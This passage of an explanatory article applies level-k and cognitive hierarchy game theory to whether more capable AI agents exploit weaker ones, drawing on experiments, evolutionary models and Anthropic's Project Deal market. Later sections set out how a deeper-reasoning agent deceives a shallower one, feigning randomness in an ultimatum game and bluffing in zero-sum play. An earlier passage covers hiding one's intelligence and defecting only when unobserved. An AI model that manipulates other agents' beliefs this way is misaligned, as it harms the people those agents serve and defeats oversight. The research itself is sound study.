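# Do more sophisticated AI agents exploit less sophisticated ones? What level-k theory and the experiments show

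## The question and the models behind it

AI agents are programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. If two agents of unequal capability trade or work together many times, will the stronger one exploit the weaker? Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, which bear on this question, sort players by how many steps they think ahead about one another. They come from behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that studies how people actually choose when the result depends on what others choose.

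In a small market described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on a stronger model got better prices than agents running on a weaker one. The agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees of the AI company, each with a budget of $100, and haggled over the office chat system without human intervention. The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer. People with the weaker agent did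 not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05.

Whether that counts as exploitation depends on more than the price gap, and explaining the other factors requires a few terms from game theory.

### Games, equilibrium and repetition

A game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own, such as haggling over a bicycle. A player's payoff is what they get out of the game, in money, points or anything else they value. A strategy is a full plan for playing. A best response is the action that gives the highest payoff, given a belief about what the others will do. An action can be a best response to a belief even if the belief is wrong.

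A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, split equilibrium into the assumptions that players act rationally on their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. Enough experience with similar games tends to bring players to equilibrium. In an unfamiliar game, they have to reach it by reasoning alone, and they often don't.

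When the same players play a game repeatedly, the game in each round is called the stage game, and all the rounds together make up a supergame. The textbook chapter *16.6 Supergames* keeps the word for games that repeat without end, but experimenters also use it for games of a few rounds. Repetition changes what it is rational to do, because players can reward and punish each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from experiments on the repeated version and found that cooperation is more likely to arise where an equilibrium can support it. So an agent that would lose a single encounter need not lose the supergame if it can retaliate.

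### The guessing game and level-k

The best-known illustration of level-k thinking is a number-guessing game. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so there is no point in guessing above 67. If everyone sees that, there is no point in guessing above 44, and then none in guessing above 30. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit toward 0, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to say 0.

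Level-k players reason for a limited number of steps, starting from the behavior of a level-0 player, who picks at random without thinking about the others. Random picks average 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level 0 and best-responds with two-thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is level 1 and guesses about 22. In general, a level-k player best-responds to the belief that all the others are at level k−1, which in this game means guessing 50 × (2/3)^k, if one ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. The number of steps, k, is the player's depth of reasoning, and it takes ten steps for the guess to fall below 1.

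In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. The formal model of this idea dates from the mid-1990s. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, used experimental games with three options per player to test a theory of five types of people, who differ in how they model the other players and in how well they find the best choice given their expectations. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game for a prize of 20 German marks a round.

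In the sessions where the target was two-thirds of the average, first-round guesses averaged about 37, and nobody guessed 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth were at the third step or beyond. The best guess against these was about 25, so a player who had reasoned all the way to equilibrium would have lost to one who stopped after two steps.

Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers on the blackboard after each one. The guesses fell quickly. But when Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still two steps. People were taking about the same number of steps from a lower starting point, rather than thinking further ahead. Nagel's preferred explanation is that players adjust in whichever direction would have worked better in the previous round, which requires hardly any reasoning about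 others.

A single guess is weak evidence of how someone reasons, since a guess of 22 could come from two steps of reasoning or be random. Crawford and colleagues describe a more demanding experiment, by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in which 88 people each played 16 different two-person guessing games with no feedback. In at least seven of the games, 43 of them guessed exactly the number that a single rule predicted. Of these 43, 20 fitted level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3, and eight the equilibrium. That many exact matches is striking, because there were often hundreds of possible guesses. Still, a stricter statistical check left 33 of the 88 unclassified, mostly because their choices had no discernible pattern. Hardly anyone was a true level 0, which suggests that level 0 is mainly an assumption level-1 players make about others as a starting point for their own reasoning.

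### The cognitive hierarchy model

In level-k theory, a level-5 player believes that everyone else is at level 4, although almost nobody is. Past a certain point, each extra level therefore makes a player's beliefs about the others less accurate. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) changed these beliefs in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. In their version, a level-k player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels and is right about their relative proportions. The player's only mistake is to assume that nobody else reasons at level k or higher.

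The model also needs to say how common each level is. It gives the share of players at level k by the Poisson formula:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Here τ (tau) is the average number of reasoning steps in the population. The formula follows from the assumption that each further step strains working memory more than the last, so the ratio of level-k to level-(k−1) players is τ/k, which falls as k rises. With τ at 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. The remaining 7% or so are at higher levels.

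In the guessing game, the change in beliefs raises the guesses of players at level 2 and above. With τ at 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be level 0 and 60% to be level 1. The expected average is then 40 and the best guess is about 27, compared with 22 under level-k. A level-3 player guesses about 24, compared with 15 under level-k. Guesses at the higher levels are close together because those players have nearly the same beliefs about the others.

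A τ of 1.5 is a fairly reliable rule of thumb. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 games of other kinds and got a median of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between about 1 and 2.2. Crawford and colleagues are less sure of the Poisson form, because it requires a sizeable share of players to be at level 0, while more flexible estimates find few or none there. When they wrote, no study had cleanly separated the two models' predictions about what people choose. The choice of model still matters here because it affects how much extra depth is worth when players of different levels meet. In a cognitive hierarchy, deeper reasoners have a more accurate picture of the other players, whereas under level-k a player can reason too deeply for the opponents they face.

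Both models describe first moves, made before players have had time to learn. *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, an early statement of the second model, proposes it for games played once and for the start of repeated games. Neither model predicts what a level-2 player does in round 40, when its partner's habits are obvious. Applying the models to agents that meet repeatedly requires further assumptions about how players learn and whether they realise that their partners are learning too.

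### Three tests for exploitation

Suppose two weak agents working together earn 4 each. When a weak agent works with a strong one, the weak agent earns 5 and the strong one earns 9. The weak agent is better off by 1 than it was with another weak agent, though anyone who looked only at the mixed pair might conclude from the gap of 4 that the strong agent was taking advantage. If the weak agent instead earned 3 in the mixed pair, and the strong one still earned 9, the gap would grow to 6 and the weak agent would be worse off by 1 than with another weak agent. That loss is harm, and a study can detect it only if it includes pairs of weak agents for comparison.

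In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always another's loss. If the two roles are also alike, two weak agents would split the total evenly on average. A weak agent that earns less than a strong partner must therefore be earning less than it would with another weak agent, so there is no need to compare the two pairings. This reasoning doesn't apply to trade and joint work, where a better partner can enlarge the total.

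Even when there is both a payoff gap and harm, the strong agent's gain can come from different sources. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, such as misjudging what a job is worth, and earned its 9 by playing as it would against anyone. Or it may have worked out that this partner always gives in at the third offer, and waited for it. Only the second case is targeting, a gain that comes from predicting or steering the other player. One way to test for targeting is to keep the strong agent from learning anything about its partner and see whether it still gains as much. Exploitation, in the full sense, means a payoff gap together with harm and targeting.

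Project Deal shows a clear payoff gap, but it doesn't test whether Haiku did worse against Opus than it would have against other Haiku agents, because Anthropic ran no all-Haiku market. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those figures only compare Haiku with Opus as buyers. Opus seems to have gained at least part of its advantage without targeting weaker agents. When it sold a lab-grown ruby, it opened at $60, before any buyer had revealed anything, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku opened at $40 for the same stone and came down to $35.

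Simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers in a supply chain produced similar results. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the more capable of two models from the same developer took the larger share whether it was buying or selling, and the pair's combined result was no worse. It did so largely because it was willing to prolong the negotiation. Such patience can help against almost any partner, whether or not the model reasons about what the partner is thinking. When the models came from different developers, capability rank alone did not determine which one did better.

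### Depth of reasoning is not capability

An agent's depth of reasoning is only the number of steps of reasoning it takes about the other player. Capability is general competence, which includes arithmetic and memory as well as strategy. A more capable agent therefore isn't always a higher-level one, and the models can't be applied directly to differences in capability. For example, a grandmaster who plays the guessing game against a class of six-year-olds, and expects them to pick at random, should say 33, which is a level-1 answer.

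Part of the difficulty is that "level" can mean two things, which the usual models don't distinguish. Liu and Ziegler (2025) separate them in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*. A player may stop at two steps of reasoning because a third is too hard, or because the player expects the others to stop at one. The choices look the same in both cases. Crawford and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for people, though they call the evidence inconclusive. If they are right, a low level often reflects what a player believes about the others, not a limit on the player's own reasoning.

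There is some evidence that more able people reason more deeply. In the guessing games that Camerer and colleagues collected, the estimated τ was 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. But game theorists already know this sort of game, and the estimate for 20 company chief executives, who are presumably capable people, was only 1.0, though the small sample makes that figure imprecise. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 a round roughly doubled τ in one variant, which suggests that people can reason further than they usually do, and will when more money is at stake. Depth also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait. Crawford and colleagues cite an experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski in which a person's level in the guessing game was only weakly related to their level in a game of hide-and-seek.

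Much of the case for expecting exploitation between AI agents depends on whether more capable agents reason at greater depth. If they do, and they also judge their partners' depth correctly, the level-k literature applies fairly directly and stronger agents could plausibly target weaker ones. If greater capability mostly brings fewer mistakes, stronger agents will still earn more in many settings, but level-k models will explain little of their advantage. The remedies differ too, because an agent that loses through its own errors needs to play better, while one whose partner has learned to predict it needs to become less predictable.

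## What the level-k model implies about payoffs when levels mix

Even if more capable agents reason more steps ahead than less capable ones, the level-k model doesn't imply that they will earn more. A level-3 player best-responds to level-2 players, so its choice can turn out badly if its partner is at some other level. What a given depth of reasoning earns depends on who else is playing and on the rules of the game.

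### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game in which the levels are easy to tell apart. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. Someone who gives no thought to the other player will probably ask for 20, so that is the level-0 request. The best response to 20 is 19 and the best response to 19 is 18, so a level-k player asks for 20 − k.

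When a level-1 player meets a level-0 player, the level-1 player earns 39 shekels (19 plus the bonus of 20) and the level-0 player earns 20. A level-2 player facing the same opponent earns only 18, while the opponent still earns 20, because the level-2 player gave up two shekels expecting to undercut a level-1 player.

Now suppose that players meet at random in a population with the Poisson shares described earlier, at an average of 1.5 steps. A level-k player gets the bonus only from partners at level k − 1. From level 1 upwards, the expected payoff is therefore

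20 − k + 20 × f(k − 1)

where f(k − 1) is the share of the population one level below. For level 2 this gives 18 + 20 × 0.335, or about 24.7.

| Level | Request | Payoff against one level lower | Payoff against its own level | Expected payoff in the mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 20 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 19 | 39 | 19 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 38 | 18 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 17 | 37 | 17 | 22.0 |
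| 4 | 16 | 36 | 16 | 18.5 |

Expected payoffs peak at level 2 and then fall, and a level-4 player earns less than one who doesn't think about the other player at all. Level-2 players do best because they reason one step further than level-1 players, who are the most common in this population.

A group can also reason further than that. Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. About 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. Against those requests, level 3 (asking for 17) would have earned the most, about 23.0 on average. Level 2 (18) would have earned about 20.4 and level 1 (19) about 20.2, hardly more than the 20 from level 0. Another 20% of the students asked for 16 or less, but few of them had reasoned further than the rest. They often described their requests as guesses, and only one explained a request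 of 16 as a fourth step of reasoning.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, where players know the relative sizes of the levels below them, no level earns less than a lower one in this game. With the same average of 1.5, levels 2, 3 and 4 all ask for 18, because each expects to meet plenty of level-1 players, and they earn 24.7 on average. Levels 5 and above ask for 17 and earn 25.5. The losses at levels 3 and 4 in the table therefore come from the narrower beliefs of level-k players. Arad and Rubinstein could fit a cognitive hierarchy with an average of 2.36 steps to their data, but the students' written explanations gave no support for that kind of reasoning.

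A player who knew the true mixture of levels and best-responded to it would ask for 18 in the Poisson population and earn 24.7. A level-2 player earns the same amount there while wrongly believing that everyone else is level 1. The informed player's advantage is that it can adjust to the population. It would ask for 17 in the Tel Aviv group, and it can never do worse on average than a player who is stuck at one level. This advantage lasts only while informed players are rare. If everyone best-responded to the true mixture, the population would be in Nash equilibrium, with requests spread between 15 and 20. Each of those requests would earn 20 on average, which a level-0 player gets for certain.

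A player gains far more from knowing each partner's level than from knowing the distribution of levels in the population. A player who knew each partner's level would always ask for one shekel less than the partner and earn about 37.5 shekels on average. A partner's level is hard to learn in a single encounter, but two players who meet repeatedly can learn it from each other's choices.

Even then, the partners would lose nothing. A level-0 player gets 20 whether the other player is level-0 or level-1, because the bonus does not come out of the level-0 player's money. In the 11–20 game, a player can target others and earn more than they do, but cannot harm them.

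### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In the traveller's dilemma, undercutting lowers the other player's payoff. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) uses a version in which two players each name a sum and both receive the lower of the two. The player who named the lower sum also gets a bonus, and the other loses the same amount. Suppose the highest possible sum is 100, the bonus is 2, and a level-0 player names 100. A level-1 player names 99 and earns 101, while the level-0 player earns 97. Two level-0 players would have earned 100 each, so this is exploitation in the full sense, although the harm is small.

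Any lower number wins the bonus here, so a player who reasons too far still earns more than the opponent. A level-5 player names 95 and earns 97 against a level-0 player, who earns 93. The gap is still 4, but the level-5 player now earns less than each of two level-0 players would earn against each other.

Even in constant-sum games, where a payoff gap between players in similar roles implies harm, depth alone does not determine who wins. In rock-paper-scissors, if level-0 players tend to choose rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock. A player one step ahead of the opponent therefore wins, a player two steps ahead loses, and a player three steps ahead ties. The less sophisticated player can also guarantee an average result of zero against an opponent of any depth by choosing each option with probability one third, which requires no reasoning about the opponent.

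### When a mismatch costs both players

Mohlin notes that when two players only want to make the same choice, all levels from 1 up earn the same, and only level 0 earns less. Level 1 picks whatever does best against a random choice, and every higher level picks the same thing because the best response is to match.

Depth of reasoning matters more when the players want to meet but prefer different places. Suppose two colleagues want to work in the same office for a day but can't contact each other, and each prefers the office nearer home. Meeting in your preferred office is worth 3, meeting in the other is worth 1, and not meeting is worth nothing. A level-1 player expects the partner to choose at random, so they go to the office nearer their own home. A level-2 player expects this and goes to the partner's preferred office. A level-3 player expects the partner to travel, so they go to the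 office nearer their own home.

Two level-1 players miss each other, and so do two level-2 players, who swap places. A level-1 player and a level-2 player meet, and both do better than they would with someone of their own level, with the level-1 player getting the payoff of 3. When a level-1 player is paired with a level-3 player, the level-3 player's extra reasoning leads them to wait in different offices, and both get nothing.

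In some games, a higher-level player earns less than its lower-level opponent because it predicts the opponent's move correctly. In Hawk-Dove, two players compete for a prize, worth 4 in this example. A hawk fights for the prize and a dove gives way. A hawk takes all 4 from a dove, two doves get 2 each, and two hawks injure each other and get −1 each. Against a random opponent, hawk earns 1.5 on average and dove earns 1, so level 1 plays hawk. Level 2 predicts this and plays dove, since getting 0 is better than losing 1, and level 1 gets all 4.

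The level-1 player therefore earns 4 and the level-2 player earns 0, even though the level-2 player's belief was right and its response was the best available. The level-2 player would have earned 2 against another level-2 player, so the more sophisticated player is the one harmed. The level-1 player gains because it cannot or will not think about who it is facing.

When a whole population has to settle on a convention, deep reasoners may have little lasting influence over which one it is. Nax and Newton (2021), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, studied players who revise their choices over time, responding to current play with different numbers of reasoning steps. In one example, players on a network choose between competing technologies. In the long run, the population almost always uses the safer technology, meaning the one a player would choose if neighbours were equally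 likely to use either. This holds for any mixture of levels from 1 up, even if the levels change over time, but a population that includes players who choose entirely at random can have more than one stable outcome.

### Markets: imitating or offsetting the naive

In a market, each participant responds to the average behavior of the others, and the effect of mixing levels depends on the direction of that response. Choices are strategic complements if the best response to others doing more of something is to do more of it too, as when a seller's best price rises with its competitors' prices. They are strategic substitutes if the best response is to do less, as when a producer does best by cutting output during a glut.

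In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989) found that, with strategic complements, naive participants have a larger effect than sophisticated ones on where an economy settles. Suppose, for example, that sellers would all charge $100 if they were all sophisticated, but half of them are naive and charge $90. Suppose also that a seller's best price falls by 80 cents for every dollar by which the average falls. The sophisticated sellers' best response is to cut their price to about $93.30, which brings the average to about $91.70. If they had kept to $100, the average would have been $95.

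With substitutes, sophisticated producers adjust in the opposite direction from naive ones. Suppose each producer would make 100 units if all were sophisticated, but the naive half make only 90. If the best response is equally strong but in the other direction, the sophisticated half make about 103. The average is then about 96, much closer to 100 than it would be with complements. The guessing game involves complements, which is why the best guess in Nagel's sessions was well above the equilibrium.

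In a large market of this kind, the sophisticated participants earn at least as much as the naive ones, because they choose the best response to the same conditions. But their presence doesn't always hurt the naive. The sellers charging $90 benefit from sophisticated competitors, who charge more and so compete less intensely than other naive sellers would. The producers making 90 units are worse off with sophisticated competitors, whose extra output pushes the price down. Both results reverse if the naive err in the other direction, by charging or producing too much. In markets, then, a payoff gap is little evidence of harm unless one also knows which kind of market it is and which way the naive tend to err.

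### Lying to a naive opponent

A sophisticated player may be able to change what the other player believes, as well as predict what it will do. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models this possibility, starting from the Allies' decision in 1944 to feint at Calais and land in Normandy. If both sides are fully rational and their interests are opposed, such a lie shouldn't work, because the defender has no reason to believe a message that doesn't itself affect payoffs. Crawford explains how it can work by assuming that either side may be a player of limited rationality or a rational player who takes such players into account.

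The slide deck *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* assigns numerical payoffs to the D-Day example, exaggerating them for clarity. The table shows the Allies' payoffs. The Germans' payoffs are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

Without messages, in equilibrium the Allies attack Calais two-fifths of the time and the Germans defend it three-fifths of the time, which gives the Germans an expected payoff of −0.2. If the Allies feint at Calais and the German commander believes it, the Germans defend Calais and get −1 when the Allies land in Normandy. If the Allies had revealed their true target, the same trusting commander would have defended the right place and earned 1. The feint passes all three tests for exploitation because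 the Allies gain by manipulating the commander's belief, and the commander does worse than against an honest opponent.

In some of the leading cases in Crawford's model, rational players exploit the others in this way without being fooled themselves. In other cases they have to randomise, which protects everyone from exploitation. A rational defender can infer the plan from a feint that always points to the wrong beach, so the attacker has to become unpredictable if rational defenders are common enough. If the Allies attack Calais two-fifths of the time whatever they have signalled, every German defence earns −0.2 on average, even if the commander believes every signal. A naive player can therefore be safer in a population with many sophisticated players in its own role. Repeated play complicates this further because the victim can remember the lie.

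### Which levels survive

If players who reason more deeply always earned more, competition should eventually eliminate everyone else. Several economists have examined whether this happens using evolutionary models, in which players in a large population meet in random pairs and a type's share grows when it earns more than the average.

*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) models a population of "dumb" players, who make the same choice every time, and a hierarchy of smarter players, who know how all the less smart ones will behave. If smartness has an upper limit, the dumb players never die out. In a game where careful reasoning leads to a single choice, a dumb player who happens to make that choice earns as much as the smartest player. If smartness also carries an ongoing payoff penalty that rises with each level, the smartest types die out.

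Stahl's players face the same game forever, which favours fixed habits. Stahl thought smart players would probably do better if the game kept changing, but argued that the comparison would be unfair unless dumb players could also have a separate habit for each game.

Mohlin moved closer to the experimental evidence by using cognitive hierarchy types and games that players have no chance to learn. Each player's level is fixed across games. In the traveller's dilemma and similar games, the highest levels take over the population. In Hawk-Dove they don't, because a choice loses its advantage as it becomes more common. With the payoffs given earlier, hawks do better than doves until they make up two-thirds of the population, and worse after that. A population of only one level can't be stable, because a level that makes the other choice would earn more. The published version, *Evolution of theories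 of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), uses level-k types and finds that lower levels coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions. Neither version needs to assume a penalty for deeper reasoning, and any such penalty would further favor the lower levels.

Mohlin also considered what happens when a higher type can recognise a lower one and respond to it directly, while two players of the same type recognise each other and play the Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, this can let the lower types survive. If the lowest permitted sum is 2, two players of the highest type name 2 and earn 2 each. When one of them meets a player who will name 99, it names 98 and earns 100, while the other player earns 96. The lower type earns less than its partner but far more than the highest types earn from one another, so when the highest types are common, a few lower types among them will do well.

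In these models, the important difference between players is depth. A different advantage comes from learning what other players want and applying that knowledge in new situations. Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012), in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, compared players who do this with players who treat every game as a new problem. In their simplest version, two players move in turn, each with two options, so a game has four possible outcomes. New outcomes keep arriving, and games are drawn at random from the growing stock.

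With n outcomes there are n⁴ possible games, but only n² pairs of outcomes that the second player might have to choose between. After 10,000 periods, a player who has to experience each game separately can handle at most about 10 outcomes, while a player who learns the other side's preferences can handle about 100. If new outcomes arrive very slowly, both types eventually learn to play well, and if they arrive very fast, neither does. At intermediate rates, the player who learns the other side's preferences learns almost everything, while the other type learns almost nothing.

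That is a strong theoretical reason to expect an advantage from theory of mind, the capacity to model what another agent believes and wants. Nax and Newton cite a later result by Robalino and Robson in which players who ignored information about others' payoffs usually died out. But the result is about making better choices for oneself, not about taking payoffs from others. The first model doesn't calculate payoffs. It also assumes a population so large that nobody gains by hiding their preferences, since no individual's choices affect how others will treat them later. That assumption doesn't hold for two agents who deal with each other for months.

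*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) gives more sophisticated players much more power over their opponents. A player with a higher cognitive level knows exactly what a lower-level opponent wants and can make that opponent believe anything about the higher-level player's intentions. Each extra level has a cost. Players of equal level see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

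In most games, even when some players can deceive others, a population can be stable only if every pair plays efficiently, meaning that it achieves the best result available to two players who act alike. If the highest-level players were getting less than that from each other, a mutant of the same level could treat everyone else as they do, cooperate better with its own kind and spread. In games where the efficient choice is also a strict best response to itself, a population of players at the lowest level is stable, because deceiving them would bring a net loss. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, where players can always gain by defecting, the 2015 model has no stable population. In the later version, *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), deception succeeds only some of the time. Under some further mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is then stable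 only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

Exploitation does persist in some special games. In rock-paper-scissors, Heller and Mohlin found a stable population in which higher levels beat lower ones, but their winnings just offset the model's penalty for extra thinking, so the lower levels survive. They found something similar in Hawk-Dove when players' preferences could depend on whom they were facing. How often to expect this depends heavily on what players of the same level know about each other. If they can't see each other's preferences, inefficient outcomes can be stable too.

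### When it hurts to be known as smart

Foresight can be a disadvantage where players depend on cooperation. Nax and Newton describe a model by Heller in which pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that eventually ends. If both players know far in advance when it will end, they stop cooperating many rounds earlier, because the threat of later punishment no longer deters defection. Evolution can therefore select against knowing the end date early, even though that knowledge would help against a partner who lacked it.

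In a November 2003 mailing list discussion of why people aren't smarter than they are, the computer engineer Wei Dai made a related argument. Dai suggested that intelligence has social disadvantages, because others may refuse to cooperate with someone they know to be smart.

For example, members of a large population might meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Half of the results become public, and anyone caught defecting against a member in good standing loses everyone's cooperation from then on. Only smart players can tell which results will stay secret, so they defect in those games, while ordinary players cooperate in every game.

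Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives both nothing, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −8. An ordinary player who cooperates with a smart one gets 2 half the time and −8 the other half, an average of −3. Defecting gives an average of 1.5. So if the ordinary players can recognise the smart ones, they have good reason to agree not to cooperate with them. The smart players then get nothing from the ordinary players and an average of 1 from each other, since they still cooperate in public. The ordinary players still get 2 from one another.

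Smart players are at a disadvantage only if others recognise them as smart. One who passed for an ordinary player would earn 2 in public and 3 in secret. Smart players could also avoid exclusion if they could prove that they would cooperate even when nobody was watching. A promise would not be enough, because a smart player would earn more by breaking it in secret than by keeping it.

Dai thought that hiding one's intelligence all the time would lose too many of its benefits, and that being dumb only in selected areas would not be stable. The economist Robin Hanson (2003) replied that selective dumbness could be stable if it was real, because people who faked it often got caught. As an example, he suggested that people may be bad at thinking carefully about economics because the ability makes others wary, and that economists, who cannot easily hide theirs, are probably less trustworthy partners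 on average. Hanson mentioned experiments comparing economists with other people, but the rest of the argument on both sides is theoretical. It applies where partners can both recognise a more capable player and refuse to deal with it, and the participants in Project Deal did not seem able to recognise one.

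## How a deeper reasoner can mislead a shallower one in repeated play

When two players meet many times, each move earns a payoff and also gives the other player evidence about its opponent. A player who can predict how the other will interpret that evidence can choose moves for the impression they make. Level-k players choose once, so they have no later rounds in which an impression could help them. The strongest theoretical case for exploitation comes from models in which players learn about each other as they play.

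### Modelling a partner who is modelling you

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) make this case using the interactive POMDP, a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi published in 2005. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that cannot see the true state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. In the interactive version, the unknown state also includes what the other agent wants and believes, including any beliefs it has about the first agent.

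This nesting has to stop somewhere, so the simplest agent just reacts, without modelling anyone. A zero-order agent assumes its partner is of this simple kind and infers the partner's goals from its actions. A first-order agent assumes its partner is zero-order, so it tracks what the partner believes and how each of its own moves would change those beliefs. A second-order agent assumes its partner is first-order, and so on. These orders are numbered one lower than the equivalent levels in level-k theory, because a zero-order agent already best-responds to a prediction, as a level-1 player does.

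An agent of order k can hold beliefs only about agents of order k−1 or lower. For example, a first-order seller plans around what a zero-order buyer believes, so to represent the seller, the buyer would need a model of itself as the seller sees it. A buyer with such a model would be second-order. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the explanations an agent already has. If the true explanation is missing, the agent shifts probability to whichever wrong one best fits the evidence.

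Alon and colleagues conclude that shallower agents are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones. They define deception by four conditions. The deceiver must expect to earn at least as much as it would from any other plan, and the victim must find a false account of the deceiver at least as probable as the true one. The false belief must lead the victim to choose worse actions than it would if it saw through the deception, and the victim must fail to notice the deception.

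In this framework, a shallow agent can't identify a deeper one because of how order is defined. Whether the deeper agent profits from this depends on the game, and Alon and colleagues simulated two games.

### Pretending to be random

In the ultimatum game, a sender proposes how to split a sum of money and a receiver accepts or rejects. If the receiver rejects, both get nothing. In the simulations, the same pair played 12 rounds. In each round, the sender had 1 unit to divide and could offer the receiver any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

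The zero-order receiver considers three kinds of sender, none of which models the receiver. One makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as they can, with one insisting on at least 0.1 for itself and the other on at least 0.5. Both start with an offer close to zero, raise it after a rejection, and never again offer more than an amount the receiver has accepted.

The receiver does best against a bargainer by rejecting the low early offers, which sacrifices little and pushes the later ones up. Rejecting a random sender's offer achieves nothing, because the next offer doesn't depend on it, so the best policy is to accept everything, which brings in an average of 0.5 a round. When the sender was one of these three kinds, the receiver quickly recognised which, and it drove the bargainers' offers as high as they would go. Alon and colleagues count this as manipulation too, since the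 receiver is steering a sender that has no model of it.

A first-order sender can simulate all of the receiver's reasoning, so it can foresee that the receiver will stop bargaining once it believes the offers are random. The sender therefore opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would rarely make. Suppose the receiver initially thinks the three kinds of sender are equally likely, and that each bargainer would open with 0.5 only one time in a hundred. A random sender would do so one time in eleven. After an opening offer of 0.5, the receiver is about 82% sure that the sender is random.

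After that, the sender cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as 0.9, so low offers don't disprove the receiver's mistaken belief that the sender is random. In the simulations, the receiver held that belief until the end of the game and didn't go back to bargaining. The sender gave up some money in the first round and later gained many times that amount.

On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its own minimum was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5. This is clearly targeting, since the whole gain comes from getting one particular partner to hold one particular belief. The payoff gap is also large, because Alon and colleagues put a deceived receiver's payoff at 0.1 a round, which would leave 0.9 for the sender.

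The evidence of harm is less direct. The 40% and 70% figures compare the sender's takings with what the receiver expected, not with what the receiver would have earned with a partner of its own order. Alon and colleagues didn't simulate two zero-order agents together. Still, the deceived receiver gets far less than the 0.5 a round it would average with a truly random sender.

The trick works because the receiver thinks the sender might be choosing at random. Alon and colleagues argue that if the receiver ruled this out, a deeper sender would pretend to be some other type, as long as the receiver would treat that type better than the sender's true one.

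### A bluff and a counter-bluff

The second simulation used constant-sum games. One of two games was picked at random at the start, and the pair played it for 12 rounds. In each round, one player chose a row and the other a column, and the column player paid the row player the amount in that cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
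| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In the relevant cases, the row player knows which game they are playing and the column player does not. Each sees the other's moves, but they learn their payoffs only at the end.

A row player that expects the column player to choose at random picks top in game 1, where top yields 2 on average and bottom yields two-thirds. In game 2 it picks bottom for the same reason. A zero-order column player can therefore tell which game is being played from the row player's moves. If it sees top, it infers game 1 and plays middle, where it loses nothing. Against this simple row player, the column player made a small profit.

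A first-order row player exploits that inference. In game 1 it opens with bottom, and the column player concludes that they are in game 2 and plays left, which loses 4 points. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points, and the largest possible gap in a round is 8. Drawing inferences that were too shallow left the column player worse off than drawing none, because it would have lost only 2 points a round on average, in either game, if it had ignored the row player's moves and tossed a coin between left and middle.

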